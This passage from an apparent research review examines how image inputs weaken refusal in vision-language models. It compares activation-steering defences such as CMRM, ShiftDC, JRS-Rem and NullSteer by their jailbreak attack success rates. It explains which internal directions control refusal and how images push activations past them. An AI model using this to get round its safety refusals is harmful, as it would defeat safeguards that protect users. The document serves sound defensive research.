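Both image inputs have positive raw scores, so they "project onto refusal". But the image has moved the harmful request away from refusal by 6, and the model now answers it. Re-centring puts the harmful image input on the refusal side and the harmless one on the other, as D'Incà and colleagues observed. Re-centring can't show which way images move activations relative to text, because it subtracts everything the activations share, including the average effect of a neutral image.

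This reconciliation is an inference from the two papers' methods, and neither paper proposes it. It fits the refusal rates D'Incà and colleagues report. Before steering, the five models they tested refused only 0.2% to 22.9% of unsafe images. If a positive raw score meant a model was about to refuse, these rates should have been far higher.

The refusal rates show that raw projection predicts behaviour poorly, but they don't prove the reconciliation. Images may have moved these activations towards refusal, but not far enough to cause one, or later layers may respond differently to the same score when an image is present. To find out, researchers would need the score for each request without its image.

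The captioning task makes that comparison difficult. Without an image, there is nothing to caption, and a model might reply "I'm unable to see an image". D'Incà and colleagues' phrase list would count this as a refusal.

### The same requests with and without a blank image

The blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because its requests never mention an image. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, both from the benchmark OR-Bench. They then described each model's refusals with two quantities from signal detection theory:

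$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H)+z(F)\right)$$

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The separation d′ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The threshold c is higher when the model refuses less often across both kinds of request. A constant push along a refusal direction would mainly change c, while a weaker contrast between harmful and harmless requests would lower d′.

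A blank image sharply reduced refusals in the "Clean" version of LLaVA-1.5, where c rose by 0.85 and d′ changed by only 0.01. The image made the model less likely to refuse without making its refusals less accurate. This differs from the weaker contrast that Zou and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because the harmful content here was in the text. Across all 22 configurations, d′ fell clearly in eight, rose clearly in three and showed no clear change in the other 11.

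Zhang and colleagues also scored activations along a refusal direction at the last input token in five models. They used text-only requests to estimate how the score related to the chance of refusal, then used the scores with a blank image to predict how refusals would change. The table gives the changes for harmless requests, in percentage points.

| Model | Actual change in refusals | Change predicted from the score |
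| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

When the reference point was held fixed, the blank image moved activations towards refusal in Qwen3-VL and away from it in MiMo-VL and one version of LLaVA-1.5. The original disagreement may therefore be partly real, since Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5 and D'Incà and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL. There is also causal evidence for the push towards refusal in Qwen3-VL. Adding the average shift caused by images to 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, while adding a random vector of the same size resulted in 39.

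In Kimi-VL and the Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals rose although the score barely changed. So a refusal direction can fail to capture an image's effect on refusal even when the reference point is correct.

A model's age doesn't determine whether an image makes it refuse more or less. MiMo-VL is newer than LLaVA-1.5, but a blank image made it refuse less. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 have the same architecture, but the blank image made one refuse more and the other less. In InternVL 3.5, switching on the reasoning mode changed the effect from less refusal to slightly more. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what determines the direction of the effect.

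InternVL 3.5 may be a real case of the pattern in the invented example. When D'Incà and colleagues steered it without re-centring, it refused most safe images. Their method acts only on images with positive raw scores, which suggests that many of the safe images had them. Yet in a second study, with reasoning off, adding a blank image lowered the model's refusals of harmful requests from 95.4% to 89.6%. The studies used different requests, and the second didn't measure this model's activations, so the results only suggest that it fits the pattern.

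#### Prompt length

Some of the apparent effect of images may come from the longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues replaced the blank image with neutral filler text of the same token length. The filler had a much smaller or opposite effect in 11 of the 15 configurations where the blank image had a clear effect and they could compare the two. But in Gemma 3 12B, the filler increased the tendency to refuse more than the image did (a threshold shift of 0.85 compared with 0.65).

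Images projected onto refusal most clearly in the plot for the smaller Gemma 3 4B. If that model reacts to length in the same way, part of the effect D'Incà and colleagues attribute to the visual modality could be a response to extra tokens.

### The request and the picture

The effect of an image also depends on the request. Wei and colleagues found that images barely moved harmless inputs along their direction in LLaVA-1.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image greatly reduced the Clean version's refusals of harmless requests. Wei and colleagues used ordinary questions about images, which the model would normally answer. The requests in Zhang and colleagues' study sounded risky enough for the model to refuse about a fifth of them as text, so its refusal rate could fall when the image was added.

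Image content seems to matter less in some experiments than in others. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary photographs unrelated to the request changed the threshold about as much as a blank image. Across the 22 configurations, the effects of a blank image and a single photograph correlated at 0.97.

Li and colleagues also tested pictures related to the harmful request. Nine of their ten models refused explicitly harmful text less often with a harmful picture than with a safe photograph, and the tenth refused equally often. The difference was largest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

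| Image added to the harmful text | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90.7% |
| Blank | 85.2% |
| Safe photograph | 90.9% |
| Harmful picture | 76.9% |

Harmful pictures had the opposite effect on harmless questions, which all ten models refused more often when a harmful picture was attached. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 41.6%. The published table has no blank-image rates for these questions, so some of the increase could come from the presence of any image. Still, an average shift taken over harmful and harmless requests could hide two opposite effects.

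### An experiment that could decide

Existing results show that raw projection doesn't predict refusal and that the sign of the image-induced shift varies between models. They don't show which way images moved Gemma 3's activations relative to text, or whether images change how recent models represent harm. Li and colleagues tested all the necessary image conditions but compared them by refusal rate, not by scores along a direction. Zhang and colleagues measured a refusal direction with and without a blank image, but didn't measure a harmfulness direction or test a related image. No published study appears to have measured both directions under all the necessary image conditions.

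An experiment to settle this question would use the models that D'Incà and colleagues tested, with LLaVA-1.5 for comparison. Each model would receive the same harmful and harmless requests with no image, a blank image and a related image. The requests must make sense without an image. Because adding an image makes the prompt longer, the experiment would also need a control that uses filler text of the same length instead.

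Researchers would score every input on two directions computed from text, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. To separate the two, the texts must include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Following Zhao and colleagues, researchers would measure harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the last token of the prompt. They would put the image first so that it can affect both measurements.

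By contrast, Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request in 19 configurations, and refusal still changed clearly in 14 of them. In those 14, the image affected refusal without changing the activations at the request's tokens, although the model could still have reassessed the harm at later tokens.

If images make harmful requests look safe to a model, the harmfulness and refusal scores should both fall for those requests. If the model still detects the harm but fails to refuse, only the refusal score should fall. If images push activations towards refusal whatever the request, the refusal score should rise by a similar amount for harmful and harmless requests, even when the image is blank. The result may vary between models.

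The experiment would also test the reconciliation proposed above, under which many texts have positive raw refusal scores even when the model answers them. If answered texts score near or below zero while images score far above it, the reconciliation fails for that model. Researchers would then have to explain why the model still answers when its activations have moved so far towards refusal.

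## What removing the image-induced shift achieves

If images weaken refusal by moving activations, moving the activations back should restore it. Several groups have built corrections based on this idea, applied at inference time without retraining. The corrections undo different parts of the shift, so their results are also evidence about which part weakens refusal.

In an invented example, an activation's first coordinate holds information about the picture and its second holds a refusal score. A harmful request has the activation (1, 6) as text, (5, 4) with a blank image and (9, 2) with a related picture. Subtracting the shift caused by the blank image, (4, −2), from the activation with the picture gives (5, 4), which restores half of the lost score but also removes half of the information about the picture. Resetting only the second coordinate to its text value gives (9, 6), which restores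 the full score and keeps all the information about the picture.

### CMRM removes the whole shift

Liu and colleagues followed their blank-image experiments with CMRM, which changes the activation at the last input token in every layer:

$$\hat h=h(I,T)+\alpha\,[\,h(T)-h(B,T)\,]$$

Here I is the image, T the text and B a blank image. The bracket is the blank image's shift with its sign reversed, and α is normally 1. (The paper also prints a version with the opposite sign, which would push activations further from text and is presumably a slip.)

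The sample-level version computes the bracket for each request. It needs no labelled data, but the model must also process the text alone and the text with a blank image. The dataset-level version computes one direction per layer in advance, using a fifth of each of the two safety test sets and some ordinary image questions. This direction is the first principal component of the differences. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so the direction may not match the average shift. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average response time on the harmful questions rose from 1.13 seconds to 1.38 with the dataset-level version and 1.42 with the sample-level version.

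On the 1,110 harmful questions with their original images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 61.5% to 5.4% with the dataset-level version and 3.2% with the sample-level version, close to the 1.9% for the questions alone. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about two points. With blank images, the sample-level version reduced the unsafe rate to 1.2%, but that result is nearly guaranteed because the formula returns h(T) when I is blank and α is 1.

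Some of the safe responses may be signs of damage to the model. When asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA with the sample-level version replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." A judge that checks only for harmful content counts this as a success. At an α of 0.7, the model replied that using skis to cause harm isn't appropriate, which is much better evidence that it understood the question.

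### ShiftDC removes the part along a text safety direction

ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, compares the image input with a version that has a caption C in place of the image:

$$\hat h=h(I,T)-\frac{[\,h(I,T)-h(C,T)\,]\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

The safety direction s points from harmful to harmless. Taking the dot product of both sides with s gives ĥ·s = h(C,T)·s, so ShiftDC makes the activation's component along s match the captioned version's and changes nothing else. Computing s requires 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests with captions. At run time, the model must write a caption and then process the captioned request, which raised the average time per response on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds.

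Removing the image-induced shift lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate in the eight clearly harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench from 53% to 10% for images of written text and from 18% to 8% for generated pictures. The model's score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, stayed at about 1,863. The attack success rates were calculated using the generous list of refusal phrases described earlier, so they probably understate how often the model still gave harmful answers.

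ECSO, an earlier method, achieves much of this by replacing the image with its caption, which brought the rate for images of written text down to 13%. ShiftDC did slightly better while keeping the image and copying only one number per layer from the captioned version. On this benchmark, the score along s therefore seems to account for most of the caption's effect on refusal.

ShiftDC also improved the models' accuracy when Zou and colleagues asked them whether each request was harmful. Accuracy on image inputs rose to about the level for captioned inputs, while false alarms on harmless datasets rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is some of the best evidence for their account because it concerns the models' judgement as well as their refusals. However, a caption can name a danger that the model hadn't inferred from the picture, and in such cases ShiftDC may be supplying a missing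 judgement of harm rather than removing a distortion.

### JRS-Rem removes the part along the jailbreak direction

Wei and colleagues compare the image input with the same text without an image, and use their direction d, which points from refused to answered requests. With Δh as the image-induced shift and p = Δh·d, their correction is

$$\hat h=h(I,T)-p\,d\quad\text{if}\quad \frac{p}{\|\Delta h\|}>0.2$$

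JRS-Rem resets the score along d to its value for the text alone, but only when the image has moved the activation clearly towards answering. Each model needs its own direction d, computed from 50 answered and 50 refused harmful requests with images from HADES. The method adds two passes over the prompt but needs no caption.

On HADES requests with combined images, removing more of the component steadily lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate:

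| Part of the component removed | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.9% |
| Half | 46.2% |
| 80% | 20.3% |
| All | 12.4% |
| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2% |

JRS-Rem may overcorrect the shift, leaving the activation further towards refusal than the text-only version. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so a correction at one layer is still present at the next. If the method measures p in separate passes before correcting anything, as its two extra passes suggest, it subtracts much of the same shift again at later layers. The other corrections that act at many layers may have the same problem.

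### VLM-Guard strengthens refusal without measuring the shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, take their directions from the safety-trained backbone. They use 64 harmful and 64 harmless text questions, subtract the activations pair by pair, and keep the main directions of the differences as the rows of a matrix V. The paper gives two operations:

$$h'=h-hV^{\top}V,\qquad h^{*}=h+\alpha\,g\,hV^{\top}V$$

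The first operation deletes the activation's component along the safety directions. The second amplifies that component if the gate g is open, which requires a positive score along the first direction. Applying the second to the output of the first would have no effect, because no component would be left to amplify. The paper doesn't explain how the two are meant to work together. The amplifying step resembles the formula D'Incà and colleagues started from before they developed MARS.

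On 100 harmful instructions, a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 15% to 34%, and VLM-Guard lowered it to 6%. VLM-Guard also lowered the rate for text alone to 4%, so it made the model more cautious in general. It saves computation by never comparing an input with a text version, but this means its success can't show what the image did to the activation. The tests of response quality measured only fluency and included no harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse.

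The paper blames the encoder gap for the loss of refusal. VLM-Guard acts entirely inside the backbone, so its results don't test that claim.

### The corrections side by side

Wei and colleagues also ran CMRM, ShiftDC and JRS-Rem on the same models. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates (%) for explicitly harmful text with generated pictures, and the last three show scores on harmless benchmarks. AdaShield is a prompt that tells the model to check the input for harm.

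| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3 | 80.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 73.8 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2 | 44.3 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| ECSO (captions) | 30.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
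| AdaShield (prompt) | 28.4 | 32.6 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |

JRS-Rem is clearly the best here, with the lowest attack success rates and almost no loss of ability. But the comparison has several problems.

CMRM badly damaged the model, which scored 679.8 on MME, slightly less than the 700 it would get by always giving the same answer. MME has 14 parts, each scored out of 200, and asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Always giving the same answer earns 50 points per part. In its creators' tests, CMRM lowered LLaVA's ScienceQA score by about two points, compared with almost 19 here. ShiftDC also lowered the MME score by 182 points, whereas Zou and colleagues found no loss. The implementation or the test conditions must differ, so these figures may not show either method at its best.

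JRS-Rem also had an advantage over the other methods because its direction was computed entirely from HADES image inputs that the model had already answered or refused. Wei and colleagues excluded those requests from the test, along with every other image for the same text. They also computed directions from MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K, which gave attack success rates of 13.2% and 13.6% on HADES with combined images, compared with 12.4% for the HADES direction. JRS-Rem's lead therefore doesn't depend on computing the direction from the same benchmark used for testing. It may still depend on labelled image examples. CMRM doesn't use these, and ShiftDC computes its direction from captioned text.

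The results for the other two, CMRM and ShiftDC, depend heavily on the benchmark. CMRM lowered the rate by 31 points on MM-SafetyBench but by less than 4 on HADES, and ShiftDC lowered it by 36 points on MM-SafetyBench and 10 on HADES. ShiftDC's direction used harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench, which could have helped it on that benchmark, but CMRM used none and also did much better there. I don't see an explanation in the data for why HADES is so much harder for both.

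The ranking also varies between models. In ShareGPT4V-7B, ShiftDC cut the rate on HADES images from 58.1% to 26.4%. On MM-SafetyBench, when only the image conveyed the harm, CMRM did slightly better than JRS-Rem in the same model (11.2% compared with 12.9%), but it again severely lowered the MME score.

### Tests on newer models

All three models in the full comparison date from 2023 or 2024. Wei and colleagues also tested JRS-Rem, but not the competing methods, on three Qwen models with combined images. On MM-SafetyBench, JRS-Rem reduced attack success from 20.6% to 3.7% in Qwen2-VL-7B, from 17.4% to 4.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 6.0% to 2.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Few attacks succeeded on the newest model even without JRS-Rem, and it was the only one of the three to lose accuracy on ScienceQA, by 1.5 points.

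The audit by Yin and colleagues is more independent, since they weren't promoting a method of their own. They compared five candidate steering vectors in five models, at three layers each, and scaled the vectors to the same length for each prompt. Subtracting the average image-induced shift beat a random vector of equal length in 13 of the 15 cases, by up to 81 percentage points in Qwen2-VL-2B. It was also the only candidate that caused no measurable loss in any model family on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

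No candidate was best in every model. The average shift led in Pixtral and tied for the lead in LLaVA-1.5, but a prompt to ignore the image did better in Qwen2.5-VL. The audit can't rank the published methods, because the two candidates named after CMRM and ShiftDC use different directions from the originals. The "CMRM-like" candidate, for example, subtracts a refusal direction computed from text, while CMRM removes something closer to the average image-induced shift.

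The size of the improvement depends heavily on how one counts refusals. When refusals were identified by checking the start of each reply for listed phrases, removing the average shift raised refusals by an average of 41 percentage points. With a language model as the judge, the gain was only 8 points, because the judge also counts evasive replies that the phrase list misses and had already classed 81% to 95% of the uncorrected replies as refusals. By both measures, removing the average shift worked better than using a random vector in 13 of 15 cases, but the practical benefit could be much smaller than the phrase counts suggest.

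#### NullSteer

Other recent methods try to leave harmless inputs alone instead of undoing a shift. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, introduced NullSteer at the computer vision conference CVPR. It changes one layer with

$$h'=h+\lambda MPh$$

where λ sets the strength. The matrix P deletes every component of h that lies in the space spanned by a sample of harmless activations. For any activation in that sample, Ph is zero and nothing changes. The matrix M turns what remains of a harmful activation into a push towards refusal. Fitting M took 96 harmful examples, with adversarially altered images, and activations from refusals. NullSteer needs no extra pass at run time, and in Qwen2-VL-7B the time per token rose by less than 1%.

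With the mildest image alterations, NullSteer reduced that model's attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%, while ASTRA, an earlier steering method, reduced it to 6.1%. The model's MMBench score rose slightly with NullSteer, from 78.0 to 78.8.

Zhu and colleagues found that about eight harmless activations were enough, but using so few limits the mathematical guarantee. Eight vectors span at most eight dimensions of a space with several thousand, so a new harmless request will almost always have a component that P doesn't delete. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence that NullSteer spares harmless requests than the theorem is.

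It is also unclear why NullSteer works. In MiniGPT-4, the attack success rate was 8.4% when M was fitted only to refusal activations, and 8.6% when it was fitted only to the activation changes caused by important parts of the harmful images. If pushing towards refusal were what mattered, two such different targets should not work equally well. A control with a random target would help, but Zhu and colleagues did not include one or compare NullSteer with CMRM, ShiftDC or JRS-Rem.

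#### Separate corrections for text and image tokens

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, found one set of harmful directions from text tokens and another from visual tokens, then removed both in the middle layers. The method, CARE, needs harmful and harmless image inputs to find the directions, but only a projection at run time. Attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench were:

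| Directions removed | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Random | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| From text tokens | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| From visual tokens | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| From both | 8.7% | 9.1% |

Removing the directions found on text tokens achieved only about a third of the full improvement. These tokens came from inputs that included images, so this doesn't test directions found on text-only inputs. But it suggests that directions from the text part of an input miss much of what matters when the harm is in the image. CARE lowered scores on MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, by about 6% in Qwen2.5-VL and 3% in LLaVA-OneVision.

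### Which part of the shift matters

In LLaVA-1.5, the component of the shift along d seems to account for much of the lost refusal. Its share of the shift varies between requests, and JRS-Rem acted only at cosines above 0.5, where the component makes up more than a quarter of the shift's squared length. Attack success on HADES with combined images still fell from 84.9% to 51.8%. The threshold isn't the main reason that JRS-Rem does so little damage, because the MME score was still 1750.3 with the threshold at zero, when JRS-Rem corrects every input that the image has moved towards answering. The ScienceQA score dropped more, from 64.0 to 59.3. The rest of the shift presumably carries much of the image information that the model needs, which would explain why CMRM did so much damage in the same tests.

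However, Yin and colleagues changed only a single layer, and subtracting a vector as long as the whole shift there caused no measurable harm. CMRM's damage could therefore come from changing every layer rather than from removing too much at any one of them. Nobody has compared removing the whole shift with removing only a component of it at the same single layer and on the same test questions.

CMRM's weak result on HADES also doesn't show that the whole shift is irrelevant, because CMRM subtracts the shift caused by a blank image, not the actual picture. This leaves any effect of the picture's content in place, and Wei and colleagues found that clearer and more relevant harmful pictures move activations further along d. Subtracting the actual picture's full shift would return the text-only activation, so the model should refuse about as often as it does for text.

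Comparing ShiftDC with JRS-Rem suggests that the safety direction from text captures only part of the problem. On HADES, ShiftDC lowered attack success by 10 points and JRS-Rem lowered it by 65. Replacing the image with a caption lowered it by 47, so ShiftDC achieved only about a fifth of the caption's effect. The choice of direction may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because they also use different reference points. ShiftDC resets the score to that of a captioned request, and JRS-Rem resets it to that of the text alone.

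JRS-Rem's success doesn't show whether images distort the model's perception of harm or the model recognises harm but fails to refuse, because d is defined by the model's response. ShiftDC's effect on the models' explicit judgements supports the first explanation, at least for harm shown in images. Asking a model under JRS-Rem for the same judgements would help test this. If the model began to refuse but its judgements of harm stayed the same, the correction would be acting on refusal alone.

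## Whether steering vectors transfer between text, images and speech

MARS uses a refusal direction taken from text to make models refuse unsafe images. This may work because backbones represent many concepts along directions that text and images share. If so, vectors for harmless concepts, such as happiness or colour, should transfer too. But refusal could also be a special case, because the model's refusals are text even when the input is an image. Experiments on harmless concepts help distinguish these explanations, and experiments on speech test whether safety steering extends beyond images.

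### Text vectors can improve answers about images

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) computed vectors from text-only models and added them to vision-language models built on the same backbones. It used vectors from Gemma 2 2B for PaliGemma 2 3B, from Gemma 2 9B for PaliGemma 2 10B, and from Llama 3.1 8B for Idefics3 8B. If these vectors steered the vision-language models as intended, that would mean multimodal training had preserved the directions.

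Gan and colleagues computed the most effective vector as a difference in means. They collected sentences that express a visual concept, such as a spatial relationship, and marked the word in each that conveys it. They averaged the activations for the marked words and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences.

They then tested the models on CV-Bench, a set of questions about images. For each task, they used 500 to 600 questions to choose a layer and a steering strength, and 150 others for the test. The table gives accuracy (%) on spatial relationships for each place they added the vector. The last column is for the best of 30 prompts that asked the model to reason carefully about the concept.

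| Model | No steering | At text tokens | At image tokens | At both | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, is 11 more correct answers out of 150. The 95% margin of error around a score of 76% is about 7 points, so the individual gains are uncertain, though all three models improved. On counting questions, the same kind of vector added at most four correct answers.

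Steering at the text tokens raised accuracy on spatial relationships by 6 points on average, compared with less than 2 at the image tokens. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't require a text vector to work on image tokens. It could come from changing how the model processes the question, or which parts of the image it attends to while doing so.

The vector also carries little information about what the image contains. It points from ordinary words to words about spatial relationships in general, so it doesn't distinguish left from right. A vector for object attributes improved spatial accuracy too. Both vectors may simply make the model attend more to the relevant objects.

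The gains carried over to five other datasets with the same layer and strength, although Gan and colleagues used 25 to 50 questions from each dataset to choose which tokens to steer. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompts. The average includes a rise from 59.8% to 94.0% for Idefics3 on CLEVR, a dataset with counting questions about computer-generated shapes. Without that result, the average gain is below 6 points.

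Gan and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct test of whether a text vector can change how a model interprets an image. They took a direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text model Gemma 2 9B and added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma 2 10B at layer 20. The image was plain yellow-orange. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A random vector would be unlikely to produce such an orderly change, so at least one text direction kept its meaning at image tokens.

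### Text vectors that failed at image tokens

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found the opposite in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a version of LLaVA-1.6. They used pairs of ImageNet classes to try to make the model describe an image as if it showed something else.

Steering with vectors computed from images made the model describe the target class while keeping much of the original scene. For each pair of classes, the vector was the difference between the average image-token activations for pictures of each class, and it was added at every image token. Given a picture of hay bales on a farm and steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

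They then replaced the image-derived vectors with two kinds of text vector. The first was the difference between the vectors that the model's output layer uses to score the two class names. The second was the difference between the model's activations when it read the two names as text. Neither worked better than a random vector at any of the several strengths tested.

Rajaram and colleagues' explanation for this is that features shared by text and images become more common in later layers, but by then the model has stopped using the image tokens. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly changed the coherence of the model's descriptions, whereas doing so in early layers severely damaged it. Coherence is an imperfect measure because a fluent description can be wrong about the picture, but steering with image-derived vectors also became less effective in later layers, which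 fits the explanation.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

- Gan and colleagues got their largest spatial gains at text tokens, while Rajaram and colleagues steered only image tokens.
- A general vector for spatial relationships only has to help the model use what is already in the image. Turning hay into pizza requires replacing the content.
- Gan and colleagues averaged over many words in sentences. Rajaram and colleagues used the two class names alone, so anything peculiar to those words stayed in the vector.
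- Gan and colleagues chose the layer and strength using hundreds of labelled questions about images. The vectors came from text alone, but the complete method did not.

The main remaining conflict is with the red vector, which worked at image tokens in another model. A mismatch between layers might explain part of the difference. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the backbone's input most resemble text activations from its middle layers. Rajaram and colleagues took the class-name activations from the layer they steered, so in early layers the vector may not have matched how the image tokens represent the class. Adding a vector from a middle layer to image tokens in an earlier one could test this.

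MARS adds its vector at every position in a layer between 22 and 26. If its models also stop using image tokens by that depth, the steering works through the text tokens that follow the image. The success of MARS would then show that a text direction keeps its meaning at text positions after the model has read an image, but not that it has any meaning at image tokens.

### Eight concepts in models that write and draw

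*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test on three unified multimodal models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Unified models generate both text and images one token at a time, using the same weights. UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder aligned with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid come from tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

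Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (near or far), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red). For each concept, they made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differed only in that concept. A text pair might be "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For an image pair, they had an image-editing model change one picture towards each end of the concept while keeping the subject, pose and background the same.

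The steering vector was the average difference in activations within the pairs, scaled to length 1 at each layer. Text activations came from the last token, and image activations were averaged over all image tokens. Each vector was then added to the activations of the tokens the model generated, either in the same modality or in the other. Each test steered four neighbouring layers (eight in Emu3.5, which is twice as deep) in the early, middle or late part of the model.

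#### Measuring recovery

An AI judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with an unsteered one without knowing which was which. It had to say which output showed more of one end of the concept, such as which was sadder, and a tie counted as a failure. The experimenters chose the end at random so that the judge couldn't score well just by spotting signs of steering.

The share of correct answers over 20 prompts gives a success rate at each steering strength. The area under the curve of these rates, written AUC, is roughly the average success rate over the range of strengths. Zeng and colleagues then define recovery for images as

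$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{img}}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text}\to\text{image})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image}\to\text{image})}$$

with the corresponding ratio for text. If an image-derived vector had an AUC of 0.8 on images and a text-derived vector had 0.6, recovery would be 0.75. A value of 1 means that the transferred vector worked as well as one from the same modality.

The table gives averages over the three models and three layer ranges. Zeng and colleagues left out cases where even the vector from the same modality barely worked.

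| Concept | Text to image | Image to text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Most vectors transferred in both directions. Cleanness and chaos are especially relevant to harm because a single word can express them in text, while in an image they are spread over many objects. Text vectors for these two concepts worked about as well on images as image vectors did.

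However, a recovery above 1 doesn't mean that transfer was unusually strong. At the middle layers, image vectors had an average AUC on images of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these by the average recoveries (0.84, 1.23 and 1.29) suggests that the text vectors had an AUC of about 0.7 in UniAR and 0.55 in the other two. UniAR's text vectors were therefore probably the most effective, even though its recovery was the lowest.

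Recovery also compares vectors at different strengths. Transferred vectors needed larger strengths, and Zeng and colleagues tested each setting over its own range, which ended just beyond the point where outputs broke down. Steering degraded text more than images. At the strength where steering text worked best, fluency had fallen to about three quarters of normal, while images kept about 90% of their coherence at a strength that achieved over 90% of the maximum effect.

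#### The failure of left and right

The low figures for left and right come from few measurements, because in most settings even the vector from the same modality did not work. Transfer failed most clearly in UniAR, where the image vector moved objects left or right with moderate success but the text vector recovered less than 10% of that effect.

This is compatible with the improvement in spatial accuracy that Gan and colleagues found. Their vector separates spatial words from other words, while Zeng and colleagues' vector separates left from right. A model might use the same direction in text and images for the general idea of position, but not for a particular position.

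#### Is transfer from images to text harder?

Zeng and colleagues contrast their results with *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (Wang and Li, 2026). They say Wang and Li found that text vectors transferred well to image generation but image vectors transferred poorly to text. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images. They also computed both kinds of vector from short text inputs, and tested the effect on text with closed questions instead of free descriptions.

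The separate weights are a plausible cause. Kang (2026) found a similar pattern in training. When image understanding and image generation shared a backbone and a visual encoder, learning a skill in one task consistently improved the same skill in the other, but in loosely connected designs it hardly helped. Separate weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wang and Li also saw limited transfer from images to text in autoregressive models, the type that Zeng and colleagues tested.

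Zeng and colleagues' averages, 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 in reverse, show a milder form of the same asymmetry. Part of it comes from measuring recovery against the target modality's own vector. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image vectors are weak, which makes text-to-image recovery look high, and they also transfer poorly to text. In UniAR, where image vectors worked well, recovery averaged over the three layer ranges was 0.82 from text to images and 0.84 in reverse. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the difficulty of obtaining a good image vector more than any barrier between image directions and text. Transfer from text to images is more useful for safety anyway, because harmful text is easier to collect than harmful images.

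#### Side effects of a transferred vector

Zeng and colleagues also tested vectors for concepts that belong mainly to one modality. A vector for formal language, computed from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", led UniAR to generate images of suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. A vector from English to French sentences produced mansard roofs, vintage cars and posters with invented French-looking words. It also unintentionally made people look more feminine.

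From images to text, a vector for low image resolution made text shorter and vaguer. When describing a view from a window, the model once wrote 36 words instead of 65, called the view blurry and wrote that it wasn't sure what it was doing. With other vectors of the same size, including random ones, answers were 57 to 73 words long, so the shortening was specific to this vector. A vector for camera height controlled images well but hardly affected text.

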